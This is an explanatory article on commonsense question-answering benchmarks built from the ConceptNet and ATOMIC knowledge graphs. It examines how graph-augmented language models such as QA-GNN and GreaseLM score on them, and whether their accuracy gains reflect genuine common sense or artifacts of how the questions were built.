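# Commonsense benchmarks that combine language models with knowledge graphs, and whether they show genuine common sense

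## Common sense tests, language models and knowledge graphs

In artificial intelligence research, commonsense knowledge means the everyday knowledge that almost every adult has and rarely puts into words, such as that lemons are sour, that rain makes roads slippery, and that a friend may be unhappy if you forget their birthday. Researchers have tried to give computers such knowledge since the late 1950s. Since 2018, much of that work has combined language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, with knowledge graphs, which store facts as concepts (nodes) linked by named relations (edges). Researchers draw test questions for language models from knowledge graphs, and often connect the same graphs to the models to raise their scores. They disagree about what a high score shows.

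### Commonsense knowledge and commonsense inference

Most papers in the field trace their idea of common sense to *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004), which defined it as "the millions of basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". People leave this knowledge out of what they write because they assume everyone else has it. Much of it is also only typically true. For example, someone who falls off a bicycle often gets hurt, but not always.

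It is harder to define where common sense ends. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) counts knowledge as common sense if it concerns general concepts rather than named individuals, most people share it, and it belongs to no specialist field. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts common sense with "referenced" knowledge, which people find in textbooks, laws and encyclopedias. On this view, "Mountains are high" is common sense, while the exact height of Mount Fuji is referenced knowledge. The two features that best separated these kinds of knowledge were whether people can learn it from their own experience and whether it rests on shared belief. What counts as common sense can also change over time, according to *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024).

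Do and colleagues had three postgraduate researchers label 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a widely used test built from a knowledge graph. About 27% of the questions (plus or minus nine points) needed referenced knowledge. On a larger sample of 300, three of four language models scored five to seven points lower on the commonsense questions than on the referenced ones, and the fourth, ChatGPT, scored one point lower. That gap is thin evidence because, if 27% of the 300 were referenced, there were only about 80 such questions, and five to seven points amounts to four to six of them. Do and colleagues also quote an opposing position from a 2024 survey by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argues that the boundary between commonsense and referenced knowledge is too vague to be worth making precise and that the tests simply measure the use of world knowledge.

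Commonsense inference means drawing conclusions from everyday facts, which takes more than knowing them. *COMMONSENSEQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Where was Simon when he heard the lawn mower?" The relevant general facts are that lawn mowers cut grass, lawns are outdoors at ground level, and sound carries only so far. Combining these facts with the question leads to the conclusion that the mower was probably outdoors and Simon must have been close to it. This conclusion is provisional. If the question added that Simon was lying in bed, the sensible answer would become a bedroom near a lawn. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simple version of such default reasoning, in which a robin inherits the ability to fly from the category of birds but a penguin does not, because a more specific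 fact cancels the default.

Models tend to score higher when they train on more questions. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *CIKQA*, attribute this mainly to the additional facts that a larger training set covers. A rising score may therefore reflect more knowledge, better inference or both.

### ConceptNet and ATOMIC

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple (first concept, relation, second concept). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). Triples that share a concept connect, so a program can move from one fact to the next. For instance, one path in ConceptNet goes from "car" to "driving" (UsedFor), then to "drive" (FormOf), then to "have license" (HasPrerequisite). The table gives examples from the two graphs that appear most often in commonsense testing.

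| Graph | Triple | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | (net, UsedFor, catching fish) | People use nets to catch fish |
| ConceptNet | (gambler, CapableOf, lose money) | A gambler can lose money |
| ATOMIC | (X makes Y's coffee, xNeed, put the coffee in the filter) | X first needs to put coffee in the filter |
| ATOMIC | (X pays Y a compliment, oReact, flattered) | Y will feel flattered |
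| ATOMIC | (X calls the police, xAttr, lawful) | X comes across as law-abiding |

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999. More than 14,000 volunteers completed sentences on its website, such as "A knife is used for ...". Liu and Singh applied extraction rules to some 700,000 of these sentences and obtained 1.6 million triples, of which about 1.25 million were generic associations between concepts. Later versions added dictionaries, word games that collect facts from their players, and other databases. Version 5.5 has over 21 million edges, over 8 million nodes and 36 core relations.

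These totals overstate how much everyday knowledge the graph holds. Wiktionary, a collaborative dictionary, supplies 18.1 million of the edges and most of the multilingual vocabulary, but Speer and colleagues say much of the graph's character comes from the volunteers' sentences and the games. The entries are informal. A sample record on ConceptNet's web page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, links "an example" to "explain something" through UsedFor and keeps the original sentence and the contributor's username. A node usually represents a word rather than a meaning, so facts about lead the metal and about taking the lead can be attached to the same node.

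Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built ATOMIC, a knowledge graph about events, from 24,313 short event descriptions collected from stories, books and other text. They replaced the people in the descriptions with placeholders such as PersonX, then paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write down likely causes, effects, motives and reactions. For each event and relation, up to three workers gave up to four answers each, which produced 877,108 triples under nine relations. Sap and colleagues chose crowd workers over automatic extraction from text because people seldom write down what is obvious. Other workers checked a random sample and judged 86.2% of the entries valid.

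ConceptNet and ATOMIC complement each other. *CSKG* (Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang, 2020), which merges them with five other sources, illustrates this with a question about a woman who takes a seat at a piano on stage. The right continuation is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. ConceptNet records that pianos have keys and are used to perform music. ATOMIC adds that a person needs to sit at the piano and reach for the keys before playing. Both graphs remain in use, and *PCoKG* (2026) lists several newer graphs that follow ATOMIC's structure.

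### Language models, graph neural networks and accuracy

A language model is a neural network that learns from text. During training, a program hides a word in a passage, or cuts the passage off, and the network estimates how probable each possible word is at that point. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct word more probable. BERT and RoBERTa, which recur in the early experiments, learned by filling in hidden words.

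Researchers can put a multiple-choice question to such a model without further training. Talmor and colleagues, for example, turned the question "What is usually next to a door?" and the option "wall" into the sentence "Wall is usually next to a door". They did the same with the other options and took the one that the model rated most probable. Alternatively, researchers fine-tune the model, which means that they continue its training on questions with known answers. The network then reads the question together with one option at a time and produces a score s for each. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

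p(option i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The denominator sums over all the options, and training raises the probability of the correct one. With either method, the model's knowledge of the world is implicit in its parameters. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, contrast this with a knowledge graph, which stores facts explicitly but has gaps and errors.

A graph neural network computes over a graph by passing numbers along its edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its concept. In each round, the network computes a message to each node from each of its neighbours, using the neighbour's numbers and the type of edge between them. It weights the messages by importance, adds them up and uses the sum to update the node's list. After one round a node's numbers reflect its immediate neighbours, and after two rounds they also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. Information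 needs three rounds to travel the three-edge path from "car" to "have license".

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the chosen option matches the answer key. Random guessing yields 20% on a test with five options and 50% on a test with two, so a score means little without the number of options. In 2018 the largest BERT model reached 55.9% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 88.9% for people. Accuracy counts only correct choices, so a model that worked out where Simon was would earn the same point as one that picked "garden" because the word often appears near "lawn mower".

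### Four roles for a graph in an evaluation

Benchmark questions can come from a knowledge graph. For CommonsenseQA, crowd workers wrote questions around concepts from ConceptNet. Each question has one right answer and four wrong options, called distractors.

A knowledge graph can also serve as extra input to a language model, and the combination is called a graph-augmented model. A program finds the graph's nodes for the concepts in the question and in an answer option, fetches the part of the graph that connects them, and gives it to the model with the text. QA-GNN, built by Yasunaga and colleagues, collects the nodes on short paths between those concepts and uses a language model to score each node's relevance to the question. It keeps the 200 most relevant nodes, runs a graph neural network over them, and combines the result with the language model's encoding of the question.

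Researchers can instead use the graph as a source of training data. Ilievski and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers convert triples into artificial multiple-choice questions, train a language model on them, and then freeze its parameters. They test the model zero-shot on other benchmarks, meaning without training it on any of their questions.

Lastly, a graph can supply evidence for each question. Zhang and colleagues retrieved a small set of graph facts for every question in their benchmark and asked five people whether the facts were accurate and sufficient to answer it. Facts that at least four accepted count as gold knowledge.

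One graph can play several of these roles at once, which makes a score harder to interpret. Ilievski and colleagues counted the triples that link words in a question to words in its answer options, first with ConceptNet alone and then with their merged graph. The merged graph at least doubled the count on three benchmarks but raised it by only about 60% on CommonsenseQA, as they expected, because that test was built from ConceptNet. A model that reads ConceptNet while answering CommonsenseQA has access to the material the question writers started from.

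### Five checks for genuine common sense

Five checks help decide whether a good score reflects common sense. This working standard addresses objections researchers have raised to commonsense tests, but the field has not formally agreed on it.

One way to check whether a graph-augmented model's score depends on the content of its graph is to replace the graph's facts with false or scrambled ones. If the model does better because its graph links lawns to the outdoors, this should remove the gain. A gain that remains must have another source, such as the additional parameters in the graph component. However, the language model may already hold the relevant facts in its own parameters, so an unchanged score is evidence against the graph's contribution but doesn't show what the language model has learned.

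A model's score should also depend on the question. Talmor and colleagues recall the Story Cloze Test, in which a model chooses the right ending for a short story. Models did well on it by looking only at the endings and ignoring the stories. A pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested is called a shortcut. To detect shortcuts, researchers hide the question and record the answer-only baseline, the score a model gets from the options alone. With five options, guessing gives about 20%, so a baseline far above that shows that the options leak information about the answer.

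Another check is whether a model's performance transfers to new tests. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) cites evidence that models may fit statistical features of one benchmark that are unrelated to meaning. Such features should help little on a benchmark that different people built in a different way. Data leakage can undermine this check too, because a model may have met the "new" questions in its training text. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists leakage among the common problems of reasoning benchmarks.

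Another test is whether a model recognises the knowledge it needs to answer a question. People can often tell when they do not know enough. Zhang and colleagues give a model a question and some facts from a knowledge graph, then check whether it can tell the needed ("gold") knowledge from facts that are irrelevant or incomplete.

The remaining check is whether the answer key matches what most people would say, as it must if common sense is what most people share. Disagreement among people limits what any score can mean. This check requires good data on human answers, but *Watson & Holmes* lists the lack of consistent human baselines as another common problem.

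Researchers differ on how much each check matters. Zhang and colleagues focus on recognising gold knowledge and on transfer because they think inference is the ability worth training and the facts can come from a graph. Do and colleagues first ask whether the questions require commonsense knowledge at all, which none of the five checks covers. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* makes a more basic criticism, that many of the question sets have no formal theory of common sense behind them, so even a model that passed every check would have been tested on an undefined ability.

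## How test questions are made from a knowledge graph

CommonsenseQA builds its questions from ConceptNet through a fixed procedure, whose details determine what a graph-augmented model can gain from using ConceptNet to answer them.

### From triples to questions

Talmor and colleagues wanted questions that people could answer easily without accompanying text, but that a program could not answer by matching associated words. They first removed ConceptNet triples with very general relations, such as RelatedTo, or relations they expected models to find easy, such as IsA. They also removed triples in which a concept was longer than four words or not in English, and triples whose two concepts had almost the same spelling. That left 236,208 triples over 22 relations. The first concept in each triple is the question concept, which the question has to mention, and the second is the answer concept.

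Concepts picked at random from the graph make poor distractors, because a model can rule them out on superficial grounds. Talmor and colleagues therefore put the triples into groups of three that share a question concept and a relation and differ only in the answer concept. ConceptNet yielded about 43,000 such groups.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the question concept and the three answer concepts of a group, but not the relation between them. They wrote three questions per group, so that each answer concept was the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other two. They were instructed to avoid giveaway words, such as "open" in a question whose answer is "door". Workers then added two more wrong answers to each question, choosing one from the other concepts that ConceptNet links to the question concept by the same relation and making up the other.

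To check the questions, two workers from a separate group tried to answer each one and could mark it as unanswerable. A question stayed if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This check removed 15% of the questions. Talmor and colleagues also accepted only writers whose questions passed at least 75% of the time.

Workers wrote 16,242 questions, of which 12,247 were kept, at a cost of about $0.33 each. The public release has 12,102 questions. It replaced an earlier version, which had 9,500 questions with only three options each. For that version, Talmor and colleagues also ran a Google search on every question together with each option, and dropped the question if the right answer appeared much more often in its results than the wrong answers did in theirs.

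### The river questions

One group has "river" as its question concept, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" as its three answer concepts, and AtLocation as its relation, which links a thing to a place where people find it. The table gives shortened versions of the three questions from this group, with the options from Tel-Aviv University's *Question Answering Challenge Targeting Commonsense Knowledge*, the dataset's official page.

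| Question about a river (shortened) | Right answer | Distractors from the group | Added distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does an upright cup catch water on a sunny day? | waterfall | bridge, valley | pebble, mountain |
| Where can you stand to watch water fall and stay dry? | bridge | waterfall, valley | stream, bottom |
| Where are you if you are crossing with wet feet and a dry body? | valley | waterfall, bridge | bank, island |

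ConceptNet's triples record only that a river can be at a waterfall, a bridge or a valley. To answer the first question, a person also has to know that an upright cup fills from above and notice that the sunny day rules out rain. To answer the second, they have to know that a bridge keeps people clear of the water. The third question is weaker because wet feet do not suggest a valley. A person has to reach that answer by elimination, since their feet would be dry on a bridge and their whole body would be wet under a waterfall. This eliminates the other two original options, but someone could still argue for "bank", which a worker added later.

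### What the questions contain

The AtLocation relation supplied 47.3% of the questions, Causes a little under a fifth, and CapableOf about a tenth. The question writers never saw the relation, so these shares describe the triples better than the questions. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation group but concerns a social custom. Talmor and colleagues also labelled 100 questions by hand with the kinds of knowledge a person would use. Spatial knowledge appeared in 41% of them, cause and effect in 23%, knowledge of parts and wholes in 23%, and social convention in 15%. The average question needed 1.75 kinds.

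Although 122 people wrote questions, ten of them wrote more than 85% of the total. Writers have habits, and a model can learn them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained a smaller version of BERT to name the author of a CommonsenseQA question. For the five most productive writers it reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. (F1 combines how many of a writer's questions the model finds with how often its guesses are right, and 1 is perfect.)

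It is less clear whether these habits raise scores. When Geva and colleagues told the model who had written each question, its accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. They also held out the questions of each of the five main writers in turn and trained the model on everyone else's. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy ranged from 3.8 points lower to 7.7 points higher, partly because some people write easier questions than others. The clearest evidence came when they moved 10% to 30% of the held-out writer's questions into the training data, and accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. The usual random split puts the same few writers in both training and test data, so its scores include some of this benefit.

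### First scores and the human comparison

Methods with no training on the questions did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, with the best reaching 29.1%. Among the trained models, BERT-large reached 55.9%, GPT (an early OpenAI language model) 45.5%, and no other exceeded 34.1%. A reading-comprehension model given snippets from Google searches scored only 32.0%.

Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 questions by what made them hard for BERT-large. The model got 77.7% right on the 35 or so whose wording hinted at the answer. It got 23.8% right on questions where the answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met only one. For example, one question asks for something both cool and sweet to enjoy on a hot day, and the answer is "eat ice cream" rather than "fresh cake". The model got 35.4% right on questions whose correct answer was more specific than one of the distractors,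 partly because some of these questions are flawed. One asks where you may be if you are buying pork chops at a corner shop, and the answer key marks "iowa" as correct and "town" as wrong.

Flaws of this kind also limit human accuracy. Talmor and colleagues drew 100 questions at random and collected five answers to each from workers who had not written any questions. The majority answer was correct 88.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points either way because the sample was small. People had scored 95.3% on the earlier version with three options.

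A majority vote also tends to do better than one person. If five people each answered 75% of the questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, their vote would be right about 90% of the time. Real people tend to get the same bad questions wrong, which shrinks the advantage, so a typical individual probably scored below the vote's 88.9% but well above 75%. Later comparisons that treat 88.9% as an ordinary person's score therefore somewhat overstate how well one person does.

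In one control experiment, Talmor and colleagues kept the questions and right answers but replaced all the wrong answers with random ConceptNet concepts. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. Finding an answer on the right topic was therefore nearly a solved problem in 2018, and most of the remaining difficulty lay in choosing between options that all fit the topic.

In the other control, Talmor and colleagues changed how they divided the data. The standard random split can put one river question in the training data and another in the test data, while the alternative split by question concept keeps all the river questions together. BERT-large did better on the concept split, with 63.6% against 55.9%, and GPT gained ten points, although tests on unfamiliar material are usually harder. Talmor and colleagues suggest that models memorise pairs. A model that has learned to answer "waterfall"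 for "river" will tend to choose "waterfall" again when the right answer is "bridge", and by design "waterfall" will be among the options. They made the random split the main one because it is harder.

This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the small overlap between the training and test data. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, found that only 15.78% of the pairs of question concept and right answer in the test examples also occur in the training examples. So for most test questions, a model cannot find the answer by memorising training pairs, and those pairs may suggest a wrong one.

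Researchers who want an official test score must send their predictions to Tel-Aviv University, which keeps the test answers hidden and evaluates a submission at most once every two weeks. Many instead use an in-house split of the public questions, usually with 8,500 for training, 1,221 for development and 1,241 for testing.

### What a model gains from the graph behind the questions

ConceptNet supplied the question concept and four of the five options of every CommonsenseQA question, which could favour models that use the graph. The dataset's makers mark such models on Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, noting that ConceptNet may help them rule out the wrong answer written by a worker, leaving four options. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), which introduced a language model that does not use ConceptNet, gives the same reason for the leaderboard's two categories. The university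 later stopped accepting submissions that use ConceptNet.

The size of this advantage can be estimated from how the questions are built. Suppose that "mountain" is the option the worker made up in the question about the cup. ConceptNet then has an AtLocation edge from "river" to "waterfall", "bridge", "valley" and "pebble", but none to "mountain". A program that knows nothing about cups or water can look up these edges and eliminate "mountain". Guessing among the remaining four options is right 25% of the time, compared with 20% for all five, so the lookup raises a guesser's accuracy by five percentage points.

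The lookup cannot narrow the choice further, because it returns the same result for all four remaining options. Adding edge strengths would not help much, because "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" appear in all three river questions with the same edges from "river". A rule that uses only those edges ranks the three concepts in the same order every time, so it can be right on at most one question in three. To do better, a program has to use the question's details about cups, wet feet or staying dry.

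For a trained model, the gain could be smaller or larger than five points. Suppose that BERT-large, which got 44.1% of the questions wrong, spread its errors evenly over the four distractors. It would then have picked the worker's option on about 11% of the questions. If it could rule that option out and its second choice were right half the time, its accuracy would rise by about 5.5 points. If its second choice were always right, the gain would be about 11 points, the most possible. These figures assume that ConceptNet never links the worker's option to the question concept, which will sometimes be false because workers could choose something already in the graph.

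Some systems process linked and unlinked options differently, which could let the model tell them apart. *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering* (2020) describes a method that looks for a direct edge between a concept in the question and a concept in the option. If there is one, the method selects that triple. If not, it gathers all the triples that contain the option's concept and ranks them by their weight in ConceptNet and by how rare their relation is among them. The model therefore reads a different kind of fact for an unlinked option, and it could learn in training that such options are usually wrong.

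In the early results, one untrained method picked the option whose word vector (a list of numbers representing a word) was most similar to the question's. It scored 29.1% with vectors built for ConceptNet's nodes and 22.3% with GloVe vectors, which come from text alone. With random distractors, the scores rose to 54.0% and 26.8%. ConceptNet's vectors were thus much more useful for rejecting concepts unconnected to the question than for choosing among connected ones, as the argument above predicts. Their advantage disappeared in trained models, where GloVe did slightly better in all three designs that Talmor and colleagues tested with both kinds of vector.

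*Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (Liu, Cohn and Frermann, 2021) provides a more direct test by comparing ConceptNet with a graph that had no part in making the questions. More than 90,000 people built that graph by writing the first words that came to mind in response to about 12,000 cue words, such as "hike" in response to "camping". Its edges have no relation labels. When each graph was connected to the same language model in the same way, the model averaged 75.6% on CommonsenseQA with ConceptNet and 74.4% with the word associations, compared with 73.8% with no graph.

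The gain over using no graph was 1.8 points with ConceptNet and 0.6 with the word associations. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between the two graphs was not. Each average comes from only three training runs, too few to distinguish an advantage of about one point for the graph the questions were made from from chance. Liu and colleagues also merged ConceptNet's 17 relation types into seven, and then into one. Accuracy improved, which suggests that the names of the relations contributed little.

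The overlap between CommonsenseQA and ConceptNet can also help a model that never exploits the fifth option. Every question concept and at least four options per question are nodes in ConceptNet, so a system that searches the graph for them will nearly always find something. This may not be true of the questions people ask in ordinary life, so a gain on CommonsenseQA may overstate how often the graph would be useful elsewhere.

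*mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) followed the same steps in eight languages but used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to write the questions and both added distractors. Only three of the five options then come from the graph, so by the same reasoning a guesser who could eliminate the other two would be right 33% of the time. The cost fell to $0.002 a question. Human checking also decreased, because people reviewed only the questions that the language model had failed to answer correctly. In the English test set, no person checked 1,071 of the 1,363 questions.

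### SocialIQA and OpenBookQA

*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) tests reasoning about people's motives, feelings and next steps. Workers turned event descriptions from ATOMIC into sentences with names, so "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" became "Alex spilled food all over the floor". A program then generated a question from one of ATOMIC's nine relations, such as what Alex will want to do next. Workers expanded the sentence into a short situation, edited the question where necessary and wrote two right answers.

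Workers wrote some of the wrong answers by hand. For others, Sap and colleagues showed workers the same situation with a different question, and used the right answers to that question as wrong answers to the original. For example, "I have slippery hands" is a sensible answer to what happened before the spill, but not to what Alex will do next. Because the workers were trying to answer correctly, these wrong answers lack the odd tone that deliberate mistakes often have. Each final question has one right answer and two wrong ones, and a majority of checkers had to agree on the right one.

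SocialIQA has no counterpart to CommonsenseQA's unlinked fifth option, since workers wrote all the options and none is a node from the graph. Its overlap with the source graph is different, because a model that can read ATOMIC may find the event behind a question, together with what other workers wrote about its causes and effects. Sap and colleagues kept all the questions about one event in the same part of the data, but a model that has the whole graph still has access to that event. This too is an inference from how the questions were made.

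OpenBookQA provides a comparison because workers wrote its questions without using ConceptNet or ATOMIC. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*) modelled it on open-book exams, with a list of 1,326 elementary science facts as the "book". Each worker received one fact, such as that metal conducts heat, and thought of a second, everyday fact to combine with it, such as that steel is a metal. The worker then used both facts to write a question with four options. In this case, the question asks which option would let the most heat through, and the answer is a steel spoon.

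The worker then had to revise the question until two simple programs both failed on it. One looked for sentences with matching words and the other relied on word associations. Five new workers then answered the question, and it stayed only if at least four were right. Of 8,140 questions, 5,957 passed. The questions were meant to combine facts, but in a sample of 100, 21% did not need the science fact.

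| Test | Starting material | Options | Questions | Guessing | Best early model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | ConceptNet triples | 5 | 12,247 | 20% | 55.9% | 88.9% |
| SocialIQA | ATOMIC events | 3 | 37,588 | 33.3% | 64.5% | 84.4% |
| OpenBookQA | science facts | 4 | 5,957 | 25% | 50.2% | 91.7% |

The early OpenBookQA score is for models that had no outside facts. The human scores in the table are not strictly comparable because each team measured them differently. Mihaylov and colleagues estimated theirs from the same five answers they used to decide whether to keep each question, which would tend to inflate the score. They subtracted three points to allow for sampling error, and new answers to 300 questions gave between 88.6% and 91.6%, so any inflation is small.

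Mihaylov and colleagues also tried adding ConceptNet. A small neural network scored 55.8% when given the science fact behind each question and 53.7% when also given facts from ConceptNet. The drop is within the variation between training runs, but there was no sign that ConceptNet helped. The network scored 76.9% when given the everyday fact that the question's author had in mind, so everyday knowledge was valuable on this test, but the facts retrieved from ConceptNet did not supply it.

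## Accuracy with and without a knowledge graph

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built several graph-augmented models for CommonsenseQA, and most of them scored higher than the same language model without a graph. These comparisons are most of the evidence for combining the two. Interpreting the gains requires knowing how the models use the graph and whether the gains are larger than chance would produce.

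### How a graph-augmented model scores an option

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sets out the procedure that most later models follow. The model scores one option at a time. For example, it might score "schoolroom" as the answer to a question about where a child is likely to sit at a desk.

A program first matches words in the question and the answer option to concepts in ConceptNet, here "child", "sit", "desk" and "schoolroom". The matching is crude. For the question "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", exact matching picks out "sort", which is irrelevant, and "close", which has several meanings.

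The program then searches ConceptNet for short paths between the question's concepts and the option's concepts. One path goes from "child" to "classroom" (AtLocation) and then to "schoolroom" (Synonym). The concepts and edges on all these paths form the subgraph for that option.

The language model reads the question and the option together and produces a vector s that represents the text. A graph component, usually a graph neural network, reads the subgraph and produces another vector, g. A small neural network f combines the two into one score:

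score(question, option) = f(s, g)

The model scores the other four options the same way and picks the highest-scoring of the five. Training usually adjusts the language model, the graph component and f together.

The vector g can encode both the content of the facts, such as that children are found in classrooms, and the shape of the subgraph. Lin and colleagues note that shorter and denser connections between question and option could themselves indicate a plausible answer. A model could therefore gain accuracy without using the meaning of any fact.

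### What each model changed

KagNet's main problem was that many paths in ConceptNet have nothing to do with the question. Lin and colleagues used a separate model to rate how plausible each triple is, multiplied the ratings along each path, and dropped the low-scoring paths. A graph neural network then updated the concepts' vectors, a second network read each remaining path edge by edge, and learned weights set how much each path counted. The drawback is that the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

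Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, removed that bottleneck with a model named MHGRN. An ordinary graph neural network passes messages along one edge per round, while MHGRN passes them along whole paths in a single round without listing the paths one by one. It weights each path by its sequence of relations, so it can learn to discount sequences that make little sense, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. Accuracy peaked with paths of three edges and fell with four, which Feng and colleagues attribute to noise in longer paths.

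KagNet and MHGRN process the text and the graph separately and combine them late. In QA-GNN, Yasunaga and colleagues added to the subgraph a node that represents the question and option together, and connected it to the concepts the text mentions. The text can then influence the graph in every round of message passing, and the graph can influence the model's representation of the text. On the 1,221 development questions, cutting those connections lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 74.8%. Removing only the relevance scores that QA-GNN gives each node lowered it to 75.6%.

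Yasunaga and colleagues expected this design to help with negation. One question asks what kind of thing a round brush is if it is not meant for hair. RoBERTa, the language model inside QA-GNN, chose "hair brush" on its own, while QA-GNN chose "art supply". On test questions with negation, RoBERTa scored 54.2% and QA-GNN 58.8%, but few questions contain negation. *GREASELM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) reports 83 among the development questions. If the test set has a similar share, the 4.6-point gain amounts to about four questions.

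Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues built GreaseLM, which mixes text and graph information more often than QA-GNN does. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each of GreaseLM's upper layers, one extra slot in the text and one extra node in the graph exchange information through a small network, so facts from the graph can affect how the model represents individual words. In QA-GNN, the language model compresses the whole text into a single vector before the graph receives any of it.

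### Writing triples out as sentences

A simpler method needs no graph component, because a language model can read facts as ordinary text. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Enhanced Commonsense Question Answering via Knowledge-to-Text Transformation*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2021) found paths in ConceptNet much as Lin and colleagues did, then turned them into sentences in three ways. They used fixed templates, which turned (puzzle, IsA, problem) into "puzzle is a problem"; a paraphrasing program, which made such sentences more fluent; and a search engine, which found Wikipedia sentences that mention the same concepts. The language model then read the sentences along with the question.

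RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 76.2% to 78.1% with template sentences alone, and to 80.8% with all three versions together. These figures are not comparable with the 68.7% that RoBERTa scores without a graph on the in-house test, so only the gains within each experiment are informative.

Bian and colleagues also replaced the graph facts with explanations that people had written for each question, and RoBERTa's score rose to 84.7%. They conclude that models use only a small part of the knowledge that could help them. But some of these explanations give the answer away. For a question about an activity that involves talking, where the right option is "confession", the explanation reads "confession involves talking". The human explanations also barely improved on the graph sentences for ALBERT, the strongest language model they tried, which scored 83.7% with the explanations and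 83.3% with the graph sentences.

In an analysis of 50 errors, the graph facts supported the right and wrong options equally in 21 cases. For example, one question was about what airplanes do as they arrive at the gate, and ConceptNet records that airplanes can both slow down and speed up. Irrelevant facts misled the model in 15 cases, and in 13 the search found nothing useful.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2023) also dropped the path search in *Graph Reasoning for Question Answering with Triplet Retrieval*. They turned ConceptNet's English triples into about 2.2 million sentences, used search programs to find the sentences most relevant to each question and option, and gave the best ones to RoBERTa. Their system can use facts that have no path to the question's concepts, and it adds no parameters to the language model.

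### The comparison on 1,241 questions

These systems can be compared directly because they were all tested on the same in-house split with the same language model, RoBERTa-large. Yasunaga and colleagues report the first four scores in the table, and the other two come from the papers that introduced those systems.

| System | Accuracy | Gain over no graph | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
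| RoBERTa-large alone | 68.7% | – | – |
| with KagNet | 69.0% | 0.3 points | 4 |
| with MHGRN | 71.1% | 2.4 points | 30 |
| with QA-GNN | 73.4% | 4.7 points | 59 |
| with GreaseLM | 74.2% | 5.5 points | 68 |
| with triples as sentences (Li and colleagues) | 75.0% | 6.3 points | 78 |

The test set has 1,241 questions, a small sample of all the questions writers could have produced. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 70%, that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,241), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice as large, 2.6 points either way.

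The margin of error for the difference in accuracy between two models depends on how often exactly one of them is right. It is about 2.5 points if that happens on a fifth of the questions, and about 3.6 points if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. KagNet's gain is far too small to distinguish from chance under either assumption, and MHGRN's is just below the smaller margin. The gains of QA-GNN, GreaseLM and the system of Li and colleagues exceed both margins.

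The ranking of the better systems is much less certain. GreaseLM beat QA-GNN by 0.8 points, or ten questions, and the system from Li and colleagues beat GreaseLM by about as much. A model that mostly counts edges, described in the next section, scored 74.5%, between the last two. So the most elaborate ways of combining text and graph have not been shown to be more accurate than simpler ones.

The papers also report how much scores vary between training runs, usually by 0.4 to 0.9 points. This spread doesn't include the variation that would come from testing on different questions, so it is only part of the uncertainty.

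RoBERTa's baseline score of 68.69%, with a spread of 0.56, appears in Feng and colleagues' 2020 table and again in the 2021 and 2023 comparisons. The later papers apparently reused the result instead of training RoBERTa again. If so, the gain they attribute to the graph would include any improvement in training practice after 2020.

### Where a gain can come from

A gain beyond the margin of error shows that the combined system answers more questions of this type than the language model it started from, but not that the graph's facts made the difference or that the model reasoned with them. The graph component also adds parameters and changes the training procedure, and ConceptNet supplied most of the answer options in CommonsenseQA.

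The answer options alone could explain a gain of this size. A graph lookup that ruled out the worker's made-up option could add roughly 5.5 to 11 points for BERT-large and 3.9 to 7.8 points for RoBERTa, which made fewer errors. The gains of QA-GNN, GreaseLM and the system of Li and colleagues all fall within the RoBERTa range, though these systems may not work that way.

In Bian and colleagues' experiments, template sentences helped less on tests whose questions did not come from ConceptNet. They raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.9 points on CommonsenseQA but by only 0.7 on SocialIQA and 0.5 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely next event. BERT gained 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 2.6 on SocialIQA and 1.9 on HellaSwag. Part of ConceptNet's value thus seems to be specific to the questions made from it, though ConceptNet may also contain fewer relevant facts for the other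 tests.

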